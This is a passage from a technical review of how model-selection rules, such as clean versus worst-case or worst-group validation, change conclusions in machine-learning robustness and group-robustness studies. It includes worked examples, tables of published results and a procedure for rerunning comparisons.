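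Their theory explains why Gaussian noise is a difficult case. In an example with two classes and two features, the first feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 84% of the time, so clean accuracy can't distinguish the two classifiers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% but the second's to 58%, because the noise is much larger than the second feature's signal.

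Noise with the same covariance as the data would not single out the second feature in this way. Miller and colleagues tested this by matching the added noise to the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In the theoretical model, ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, also improves robustness to ordinary Gaussian noise. A standard hyperparameter can therefore change a model's robustness to noise while barely changing its clean score.

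The line can also fail to hold when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, which is one reason to expect a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in adversarial training. More generally, robustness methods are meant to raise accuracy under perturbation above the line for a given clean accuracy, so a line fitted to ordinary models may not describe their variants.

### When clean gains make robustness worse

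Besides being uninformative, clean validation can favor the less robust variant. A model may gain clean accuracy by using a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, that predicts the answer in the training data but misleads elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares remedies for this problem when data is scarce and the spurious correlation is strong, conditions that also make clean scores unreliable.

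In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in Camelyon17. They retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds and between one and ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushed models trained together to rely on different features. For nearly every pretrained network, training the ordinary models for longer slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was obvious among the models trained with the penalty. In some cases the two accuracies rose together up to a point, after which accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones kept rising.

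Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trends were no longer visible. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar clean accuracy but varied shifted accuracy. Selecting on clean accuracy also hides the trade-off, because it discards the models that gave up some clean accuracy to become more robust.

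If each training run kept only the checkpoint that scored best on clean validation, rerunning the comparison with a worst-case rule can change which run is selected but can't recover a more robust checkpoint from an earlier epoch. Windmann and colleagues used clean validation for early stopping, so the 18 changed searches may understate how much the two rules would differ if each also determined when training stopped.

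The Camelyon17 evidence is limited because the trend among ordinary models covers a narrow range of clean accuracy, and the clearest pattern comes from a training method designed to produce variety. But Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard architectures and established training methods, and found inverse correlations of varying strength in four. On two of them, comparing the epoch with the highest clean accuracy to the epoch with the highest shifted accuracy showed a clear trade-off, both within each method and between methods. They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. A trade-off among existing models isn't necessarily permanent, since methods that use extra knowledge of the task have beaten those models' best clean and best shifted accuracy on Camelyon17.

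They explain the pattern with linear regression. Some features relate to the answer in the same way in every environment, while others are copies of the answer plus noise whose strength depends on the environment. Adding one of these noisy copies lowers clean error because it carries real information in the training environment. The regression weights the copy according to the noise level there, so if the noise is much stronger elsewhere, the same weight adds a large error to the prediction.

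Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to turn the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift from positive to negative. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower bound on the error under shift that depends on the noise and the nuisance features.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift is a valid test of whether a model relies on spurious features. Under these conditions, clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have one, so they conclude that these benchmarks are poor tests of methods meant to remove spurious features. Clean validation may work well for the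 shift in such a benchmark, but that is little evidence that it would work for a shift in which a feature the model depends on becomes misleading.

The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses an optimization procedure to find subsets of the shifted test data in which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. Because the procedure searches for this pattern, finding a few such examples would not be surprising. The result is harder to dismiss because some subsets contain more than half of the shifted test set, and the subsets' examples have recognizable features in common. A positive correlation over the whole test set can therefore hide a trade-off that affects a large part of it.

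### When clean validation is enough

The chance that the two scores rank a pair of variants differently depends on the pair's gap in clean error as well as on the correlation r. Let g be the size of that gap, measured in standard deviations of such gaps across the pool. In the normal model, the chance that the variant with the lower clean error has the higher worst-case error is Φ(−rg/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

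| Correlation | g = 0.1 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 42% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 28% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 52% | 72% | 88% |

Clean validation is enough when clean and perturbed scores are strongly correlated and the winner is well ahead. For near ties, it is little better than chance, even at a correlation of 0.9. Researchers can roughly estimate the correlation by scoring some of the variants on both clean and perturbed data. With BiT's 30 copies, the interval for ObjectNet ran from 0.13 to 0.71. The leading variants are worth checking separately, because the correlation among them may be much weaker than in the whole pool.

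Changing how the variants are trained can strengthen the correlation. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, kept a running average of a network's parameters during training and used the averaged network for both validation and prediction. They tested it on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, holding out one location at a time. Averaging raised the rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy at the unseen location, across the checkpoints of a run, from 0.03–0.30 to 0.52–0.90. This made clean validation a better guide to which checkpoint to keep, but it was still a poor guide to choosing between independently trained models.

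When the correlation is negative, a wider gap in clean accuracy between two variants makes it more likely that the one with the higher clean accuracy is less robust, and collecting more clean validation data does not help. The user then has to score the variants on perturbed data and decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

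## How to rerun a comparison under a second selection rule

Researchers who have kept all their trained variants can check whether a conclusion depends on the selection rule without training anything new. They choose again from the same candidates and repeat the comparison:

1. Freeze the candidate pool of every method and every baseline.
2. Score all the variants on clean and perturbed validation data, and apply both rules to every pool.
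3. Test the chosen variants under one unchanged protocol, with the same test examples, perturbations, severities and error measure.
4. Record every search in which the pick changed, with both variants' settings and scores.
5. Recompute each method effect, using the baseline that the same rule picked.
6. Compare the picks, the rankings and the effects.

A search here means choosing one variant from one pool, such as all the PGD variants trained for one dataset. Researchers should write down both rules, with their tie-breaks, before looking at test scores. Otherwise they could try several second rules and report whichever gives the result they prefer.

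### Freezing the pool and inspecting the picks

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing among neural networks that predict molecular properties, protein fitness and cell responses to drugs. For each task, they trained 48 configurations for 100 epochs without early stopping, so every selection rule ranked the same models. They stored the test predictions of all 48, which let them run later checks without retraining. They then repeated the experiment with new data splits, pools and random seeds.

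The fixed training length matters because a checkpoint discarded during training is unavailable to the second rule. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals avoids this. It also separates choosing a checkpoint from deciding when to stop training, and the two decisions may need different scores. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares scores for choosing a classifier's checkpoint. In most configurations, ranking the saved checkpoints after training by the metric that ultimately mattered worked best. That metric was no longer reliable when it was used to decide when to stop training, and another criterion often did better.

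The alternative is to rerun each search for every rule. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It planned 1,470 experiments, covering 10 methods, 49 datasets and three selection rules. Rerunning the searches lets the rule influence when training stops, but it takes three times as much computation, and different runs can fail under different rules. Between 48 and 56 combinations of dataset and method failed, depending on the rule, so the researchers repeated their analysis on the datasets where every method had succeeded. A frozen pool avoids this difference because a failed run is missing under both rules.

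The newly chosen variants are worth inspecting along with their scores. On one protein task, Nagarsekar and colleagues selected networks by a measure of internal activity instead of validation loss, and test error fell in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical network that this rule picked, 99.8% of the units were inactive and the output was almost the same for every protein, so the network was useless for telling good proteins from bad ones. Test error still fell because the test proteins differed so much from the training proteins that a constant guess came close to the lowest squared error any candidate could reach.

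### Reselecting the baseline

It is tempting to reselect only the robustness method, since the baseline seems like a fixed reference point. But the baseline has a candidate pool too, and its worst-case error can also depend on which variant represents it. Consider these made-up errors, assuming again that test errors equal validation errors:

| Variant | Clean error | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- |
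| Baseline 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Baseline 2 | 0.305 | 0.420 |
| Method 1 | 0.302 | 0.470 |
| Method 2 | 0.306 | 0.430 |

Clean selection picks Baseline 1 and Method 1, and worst-case selection picks Baseline 2 and Method 2. The method effect on worst-case error depends on which rule each side uses:

| Rule for the baseline | Rule for the method | Method effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Clean | 0.470 − 0.500 = −0.030 |
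| Worst-case | Worst-case | 0.430 − 0.420 = +0.010 |
| Clean | Worst-case | 0.430 − 0.500 = −0.070 |

When the method and the baseline both use worst-case selection, the method goes from helping slightly to harming slightly. Reselecting only the method makes its benefit look more than twice as large as before. The results differ because worst-case selection lowers the method's error by 0.040 and the baseline's by 0.080, and the last row includes only the method's reduction.

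Worst-case selection can't raise the worst-case validation error of either the method or the baseline. A comparison that uses it only for the method is therefore at least as favorable to the method as one that uses either rule for both. On test data, noisy validation scores can produce exceptions for individual pairs, but the bias remains.

When Windmann and colleagues chose their robustness methods' variants again by a worst-case score, they left every baseline unchanged to isolate the effect of selection on the methods. The results of that second selection therefore correspond to the last row of the table and may overstate the methods' advantage. The size of any overstatement depends on how much each baseline would have improved under the worst-case rule. The fragile PatchTST model described above would probably have improved a lot.

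*DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimizers (the algorithms that update a network's parameters during training), comes with precomputed baseline results. According to its documentation of the tuning procedure, anyone who tunes differently must also recompute the baselines.

### Measuring what changed

The *selection-change rate* is the fraction of searches in which the two rules select different variants. In the forecasting benchmark, it was 18 out of 28, or 64%.

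Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same m methods. Spearman's version uses d, the difference between a method's two ranks. Kendall's uses the number of pairs of methods that keep their order, C, and the number that swap, D. Without ties, they are

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both equal 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because (1 − τ)/2 is the share of method pairs that swap order. Spearman's ρ falls more when one method moves a long way. If the best of five methods drops to last place and the others keep their order, ρ is 0 and τ is 0.2.

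Both coefficients treat a swap at the top of the ranking the same as one at the bottom. With five methods, swapping either the best two or the worst two gives ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.8. Most readers care far more about a swap of the best two, so a rerun should also report whether the top method changed.

*Sign preservation* is the share of method effects that stay helpful or stay harmful under the second selection rule. It counts a change from −0.001 to +0.001 the same as a change from −0.1 to +0.1, so it should be reported with the effect sizes.

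The last measure is the increase in test error from using the wrong rule. If L is the test error that matters to the user, and the two rules pick f₁ and f₂, the increase from using the first rule instead of the second is L(f₁) − L(f₂). In the example, selecting on clean error raises worst-case test error by 0.080 for the baseline and 0.040 for the method. Selecting on worst-case error raises clean test error by 0.005 for the baseline and 0.004 for the method.

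One can also compare the selected variant with the oracle pick, the variant in the pool that does best on the test set. Nagarsekar and colleagues report a protein task in which every test protein was fitter than any training protein. Of 48 networks, the one with the lowest validation loss had a mean squared error of 22.92 on the test proteins, and the best had 20.58, about 10% lower. The Spearman correlation between validation and test losses was −0.10, so validation loss barely predicted test loss. The oracle figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the lowest of 48 noisy test scores.

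It is also useful to compare both rules with a random pick. When the same researchers tested predictions for drugs missing from the training data, every selection rule did about as well as choosing at random, although the best candidate's error was 8.4% lower than a random pick's. If both rules are close to random, they will often disagree, and we can learn little about clean and worst-case validation from that disagreement.

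### When the change rate misleads

A high selection-change rate may not change any conclusions if the leading variants perform about equally well. Suppose each pool has 40 variants with worst-case test errors within 0.004 of each other, and the method's errors are all about 0.05 lower than the baseline's. The two rules could pick different variants in every search, and the method effect would still be far from zero.

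Even a large change in error may not affect a ranking if all the methods gain about equally, but Dening and colleagues found very unequal gains. Many survival studies select models by the concordance index, which measures how well a model orders people by risk. Selecting instead by the integrated Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities, lowered that error by 0.083 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and by 0.068 for SurvTRACE, a transformer, but by only 0.001 for random survival forests. The differences between these gains are large on a scale where always predicting 50% scores about 0.25. The concordance index hardly changed for any of the three, so selecting by it had put XGBoost and SurvTRACE at a disadvantage in predicting probabilities while barely improving how well they ordered people by risk.

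Every method effect can change sign even when the selection-change rate is low. Suppose a study compares seven methods with one baseline, and worst-case selection changes only the baseline's variant, so the selection-change rate is one in eight. If the new baseline variant's worst-case error is 0.08 lower, all seven method effects rise by 0.08. Effects that were between −0.07 and −0.01 all turn from help into harm, so sign preservation is zero. The seven methods still keep their order, so both rank correlations are 1 and the top method is the same.

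### Judging a sign change near zero

In the example, the method effect moved from −0.030 to +0.010. Whether that counts as a reversal depends on how precisely the study measured each effect and on the smallest effect anyone would care about.

A bootstrap gives intervals for the two effects and the shift between them that reflect noise in the test data. In each round, a program samples test examples with replacement and uses the same sample for the method and the baseline under both rules. It then finds each model's worst fault on that sample and recomputes the effects and the shift. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of each quantity's values form its interval. Using the same sample cancels much of the noise, because a hard test example raises both models' errors. The shift needs its own interval because one effect can be distinguishable from zero while the other is not, even when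 the two barely differ.

In the forecasting benchmark, ensembling changed the worst degradation ratio on the Beijing data by +0.007 under clean selection and −0.011 under worst-case selection. Windmann and colleagues saw two other small effects change sign when they only redrew the test windows and faults. A sign change this small is therefore weak evidence that the selection rule matters.

The bootstrap leaves out the randomness of training and tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources separately on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source of randomness in training and 20 independent runs of each tuning algorithm. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and the tuning algorithm's randomness caused about as much as initial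 weights did. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement reported in a new publication.

A repeat should redo the whole search, not just retrain the winner. Three repeats give only weak evidence of an effect, because if a method has no effect and the noise is symmetric, all three differences will still have the same sign a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% for six. To save compute, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest tuning once and then varying the data split, the initial weights and the other random choices together. This estimates average performance well for the compute it uses, but it leaves out variation in which variant the search picks, which must be measured to compare selection rules.

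Finally, the comparison needs a smallest effect of interest, δ, chosen before the results are known. A method helps if the interval for its effect lies entirely below −δ and harms if the interval lies entirely above +δ. The effect is negligible if the interval fits between −δ and +δ. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

In the example, suppose δ = 0.020 and the intervals are −0.038 to −0.022 under clean selection and 0.002 to 0.018 under worst-case selection. The method then helps under the first rule and has a negligible effect under the second, even though the second interval excludes zero. It is fair to conclude that the benefit disappears, but not that the method does harm.

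*When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026), which compares neural networks that solve the equations of physics, applies a limit of this kind. It treats two methods as equally accurate if their scores differ by less than 0.003, a limit set in advance. On shallow-water simulations, two networks differed by 0.0004 (interval −0.0014 to 0.0005), so they counted as equivalent. On the study's other evaluation target, one of them led by 0.176 (interval 0.121 to 0.231). Accuracy can't explain that lead, since the two networks didn't differ meaningfully in accuracy.

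### One shared trial or separate tuning

Reselecting the baseline requires deciding whether it gets its own settings or shares one trial with the method. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* reports both approaches and shows how much the choice can matter. The task was sorting radio signals into three modulation types, after a search of 16 trials with six seeds each. On the trial where the complex-valued network validated best, it reached 72.9% accuracy and the best real-valued network reached 50.0%. When the real-valued networks used their own best trial, they reached 70.5%, and the gap shrank from 22.9 percentage points to 2.5.

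The shared trial had a high learning rate. The first update was so large that some real-valued networks got stuck, with units that no longer responded to the input, and from then on they rated all three classes as equally likely. The complex-valued network tolerated the same setting. Repeating the shared-trial comparison with different activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) in the complex-valued network made the cause clearer:

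| Activation in the complex network | Learning rate of its best trial | Complex accuracy | Best real accuracy | Stuck real runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CReLU | 0.024 | 72.9% | 50.0% | 3 of 9 |
| ComplexCardioid | 0.024 | 72.8% | 50.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Siglog | 0.040 | 70.1% | 46.9% | 3 of 9 |
| ModReLU | 0.008 | 66.8% | 69.4% | 0 of 9 |
| ZReLU | 0.0024 | 73.3% | 70.4% | 0 of 9 |

The real-valued networks used the same activation function throughout. Their accuracy rose or fell by about 20 points because their settings came from the complex network's best trial. Another experiment, on synthetic signals, varied the learning rate and the activation function separately. With CReLU settings, lowering the learning rate from 0.0236 to 0.0024 reduced stuck runs from four in nine to none.

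The shared-trial result is useful to someone who has to reuse existing settings and can't tune them. But a claim that a robustness method improves on ordinary training usually refers to two well-tuned models, which requires selecting the best trial for each separately. Researchers who report a shared trial could compare the method and the baseline twice, once at the method's best trial and once at the baseline's. A large difference between the two results would suggest that either the method or the baseline performs poorly with the other's settings.

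Searching the same range of settings for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a setting with the same name can have a different effect in each. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers for language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters during training, was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW, the usual optimizer.

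The method and the baseline should have similar numbers of trials. In the normal model of the previous section, a method with 40 trials has an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations over a baseline with 10, even if both pools have the same distribution of scores.

### How tuning has changed rankings elsewhere

Research on optimizers has the longest record of such reversals. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, start from the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Momentum adds part of the previous update to the current one. Adam also divides each parameter's update by a measure of its recent gradients plus a usually tiny constant. If that constant is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter and Adam behaves like momentum, so with enough tuning Adam should never do worse than momentum.

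A well-known 2017 experiment by Wilson and colleagues found that test error differed between optimizers. Choi and colleagues reproduced that result on an image classifier when they tuned only the learning rate, as the original experiment had. When they also tuned momentum and Adam's epsilon constant, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. On two tasks from another benchmark, wider tuning reversed the order and put Adam first. The best value of epsilon varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so leaving it at its default had seriously hurt Adam's results.

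The same reasoning gives a check on robustness methods. PGD training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, so a PGD pool can include all the baseline's variants. If it does, worst-case selection can't give PGD a higher worst-case validation error than the baseline, and a harmful effect on the test set must come from a difference between validation and test data. In the example, adding both baseline variants to the method's pool would make the method effect zero under either rule, because clean selection would pick Baseline 1 for both the method and the baseline, and worst-case selection would pick Baseline 2 for both. In practice, this means using a model trained without the method. A study should therefore state whether its grid includes a budget of zero.

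Weak baselines are still common. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, the same speedup that many newer optimizers claim. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup was only about 1.1 times for the largest models. Rankings could also flip late in training as the learning rate fell, so comparisons at intermediate checkpoints were unreliable.

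The amount of tuning and the search method matter as well as the range. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares a broad search space for AdamW with a narrow one inside it. The broad space must give the better result with enough trials, but either can do so when trials are limited. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that random search may favor an optimizer that works tolerably at most settings over one that works very well at a few. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) reports performance at a range of tuning budgets instead of peak performance alone.

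Most of this work changes the pool of variants, whereas a second selection rule changes which variant is picked from it. The statistical problem is similar, and Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) state it most generally in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They repeated the 2017 experiment with two search grids and reached opposite conclusions about whether Adam was worse. Confidence intervals did not protect against this, because they describe the noise within one grid and not the choice of grid. Choi and colleagues had already reexamined the same case, so this result isn't independent evidence.

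Their remedy is to imagine an adversary who picks the search settings and has a limited computing budget. A procedure is safe if no such adversary can reliably obtain a conclusion with one choice of settings and its opposite with another. A safe procedure's conclusions are consistent in this sense, but they can still be false. One such procedure splits a large random search into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. It is safe if there are enough groups and the allowed search distributions aren't too different.

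In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version. They trained 200 models with each of three optimizers, drew 10,000 small subsamples and counted how many supported each conclusion. The conclusion that plain gradient descent is not better than Adam had support in 78.8% of them. That was enough for a threshold of 75%, but a threshold of 80% yielded no conclusion.

Researchers can also resample frozen pools with little extra computation, since every variant already has its scores. They can draw, say, 20 of the 40 variants from each pool, apply both selection rules, recompute the method effects and repeat this thousands of times. If an effect changes sign between the rules in nearly every draw, the reversal doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky variant. However, the draws share the same trained models, so a reversal in 95% of them doesn't mean that 95% of newly trained pools would show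 it.

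## Selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy

Group robustness concerns models that fail on subgroups that were rare in their training data, rather than on damaged inputs. Researchers select variants either by average accuracy or by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the labelled subgroup where the model does worst.

Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Among the 162,770 training images, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so looking male is a spurious cue for "not blond". A classifier that labelled every woman correctly and called every man "not blond" would have an average accuracy of 99.1% on these images, but a worst-group accuracy of zero because it would misclassify all 1,387 blond men. Learning to recognize every blond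 man would raise its average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so average accuracy barely distinguishes variants that recognize blond men from variants that don't.

A group is usually a combination of a class, such as blond, and an attribute, such as male. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe the training data as a mixture of groups with shares α_g, and the data in deployment as a mixture of the same groups with unknown shares β_g. If e_g(f) is the error of variant f on group g, then

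average error = Σ_g α_g e_g(f)

worst-group error = max_g e_g(f) = max_β Σ_g β_g e_g(f)

The last step repeats the argument that showed W(f) is the highest average error under any mixture of faults, with groups in place of perturbations. Unlike W(f), the worst-group score takes almost no extra computation, because it uses the same predictions as the average. But it needs extra labels, because someone has to record whether each photograph shows a man or a woman.

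### Seven methods under two rules

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on four datasets. The datasets were CelebA, Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), MultiNLI (sentence pairs, where words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction) and CivilComments (online comments, some toxic, that may mention a religion, race or other identity). For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random hyperparameter combinations five times each. They selected both the combination and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

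They also report how much test worst-group accuracy each method loses when selection is based on average validation accuracy instead. Subtracting that loss gives the last column here. All scores are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group selection | Average selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| SUBG (discards examples until groups are equal in size) | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
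| RWG (samples all groups equally often) | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| RWY (samples all classes equally often) | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| JTT (trains twice, with extra weight on the first model's mistakes) | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| ERM (ordinary training) | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| SUBY (discards examples until classes are equal in size) | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |

The losses run from 10.4 points for SUBG to 24.4 for SUBY. The two rankings are still similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Three of the 21 pairs of methods swap places: group DRO with SUBG, RWG with RWY, and JTT with ERM. One of those swaps is at the top, so the best method depends on the selection rule.

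Five of the six method effects on accuracy, measured relative to ERM, keep their sign when selection switches from worst-group to average accuracy. The exception is JTT, which goes from +0.6 points under worst-group selection to −3.5 under average selection. The +0.6 averages a gain of 6.5 points on CivilComments, a loss of 4.1 on CelebA and almost no difference on the other two datasets, and the spread over five runs implies a standard error of about 1.0. So JTT had no measurable average benefit even under worst-group selection. The −3.5 looks more like real harm, but Idrissi and colleagues give no spread for the scores under average selection.

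Group DRO's lead also depends on the dataset. It beats SUBG by 9.1 points on MultiNLI but trails it on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI are a mild cue that helps with only a small part of the data, so discarding most examples to break the correlation hurts more than it helps.

The selection rule mattered more than the method. ERM gains 15.6 points from worst-group selection alone, more than twice group DRO's 7.0-point lead over it. A study that selected group DRO by worst-group accuracy and ERM by average accuracy would report a benefit of 22.6 points, over three times the figure from a matched comparison. This is the most severe case of the unselected baseline problem described earlier.

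Part of the loss probably comes from stopping too late. In RWY, RWG and group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaks early in training and then falls, while in SUBG it stays fairly stable. When Idrissi and colleagues limited the choice to models with weak regularization and no early stopping, SUBG lost 1.5 points and the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. A rule that favors late epochs therefore reduces SUBG's worst-group accuracy less, which fits its rise to first place when models are selected by average accuracy.

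### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

If nobody has labelled the groups in the validation set, researchers can still select by the lowest per-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this in a much larger benchmark, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and more than 10,000 trained models. They ran 16 random hyperparameter trials for each algorithm on each dataset, then ran the best setting three more times. They repeated the experiment with group labels available in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. Worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points on average when they went from having group labels in validation only to having none and selecting by worst-class accuracy.

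They also compared the rules directly. They used each rule to choose a stopping point from the validation scores recorded during each training run, then measured how far the test worst-group accuracy at that point fell below the oracle pick's. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points for four of the 14 rules. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

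| Selection rule | Mean of 12 datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| Calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) | 17.9 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 20.9 |

Worst-class accuracy, whose success Yang and colleagues call surprising, seems to work mainly because the neglected groups tend to fall in the neglected classes. In the six datasets where the shares of the largest and smallest class differ by more than 50 percentage points, selecting by worst-class accuracy does better than selecting by overall accuracy by 13.7 points on average. In the other six, where the shares differ by 20 points or less, the advantage is only 1.9 points.

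Worst-class accuracy can hide errors on a group that is a small part of its class. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so a hypothetical classifier that gets only these men wrong has a worst-class accuracy of about 94%. Something similar may have happened in CXRMultisite, which combines chest X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Its classes are the most unequal of any dataset compared, yet selecting by worst-class accuracy beats selecting by overall accuracy by just 1.3 points and still falls 6.9 points short of the oracle.

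JTT's effect relative to ERM also changes sign in this benchmark. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 7.4 points higher than ERM's with oracle selection (70.0% against 62.6%) but 9.3 points lower with worst-class selection (48.3% against 57.6%). Neither method uses group labels in training, so the change comes from selection and the randomness of the runs. The benefit is uncertain because JTT's three runs under oracle selection had a standard deviation of 10.2 points, but the harm is well outside the spread of either method's runs.

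Selecting by worst-group accuracy can also reduce precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Across models, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-class precision. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6% to 89.0%, while precision in the less precise class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. In a hospital, that could mean finding more of the neglected patients but raising many more false alarms, which selection by worst-group accuracy alone doesn't take into account.

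### When the test groups are new

In the studies so far, the worst group in validation also appeared in the test data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed this overlap in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*. They predicted star ratings from Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews, treating each reviewer as a group, and tested on reviewers who appear in neither the training nor the validation data. Each validation set has between 500 and 1,400 reviewers, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on just one of them.

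They trained 16 JTT models on each dataset by varying two hyperparameters. They ranked the models with seven validation scores and compared each ranking with the models' worst-group accuracy on the test reviewers. Besides the average and the worst group, the scores include the accuracy of the reviewer at the 10th percentile and several versions of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure from search-engine research. DCG sorts the groups from worst to best and adds up their losses with decreasing weights:

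DCG@k = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ l₍ᵢ₎ / log₂(i + 1)

The worst group has a weight of 1, the next 0.63 and the third 0.5. With hundreds of reviewers these weights flatten out, so the quantile version (qDCG) takes the reviewers at percentiles 0, 1, 2 and so on instead.

Liu and colleagues report the distance between each pair of rankings. For 16 models without ties, a distance D corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 1 − 6D²/4080. Some models did tie, so these conversions are approximate:

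| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst reviewer | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 10th percentile | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| qDCG up to the 10th percentile | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| qDCG up to the 50th percentile | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The test score is worst-group accuracy, but selecting models by their lowest accuracy on any reviewer does not reliably beat selecting by average accuracy. It is slightly better on IMDB, worse on Yelp and no better on Amazon, where neither criterion helps in choosing a model. Scores that combine many low-accuracy reviewers do best on all three datasets, though the best cutoff varies.

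Six of the 16 models had identical worst-group accuracies, so the score couldn't be used to choose among them. Small groups also make the worst score noisy, and because the test score is the worst of more than 500 reviewers, no validation score could predict it perfectly. The comparison covers only 16 models of a single method, so it isn't strong evidence for DCG in particular. It's better evidence against assuming that the validation score must have the same form as the test score. That assumption is more reasonable with four fixed groups, because the worst one in validation is probably also the worst one in the test. Accuracy on the bottom tenth is a more useful validation score when the model will be tested on a thousand unfamiliar reviewers.

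### Two rules on the same validation images

The two selection rules that Idrissi and colleagues compare differ in the labels they require as well as the metric they use, because only worst-group accuracy requires group labels. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) applies both rules to the same labelled images, which isolates the effect of the metric.

GRIT starts from pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as images of the same car against two backgrounds. A pretrained network turns each image into 512 numbers. GRIT finds the directions in which paired images differ most, removes those directions from every image's numbers and trains a linear classifier on what remains. The main alternative, prediction consistency, uses the same pairs but keeps all the directions and adds a penalty when paired images get different scores, while ERM doesn't use the pairs.

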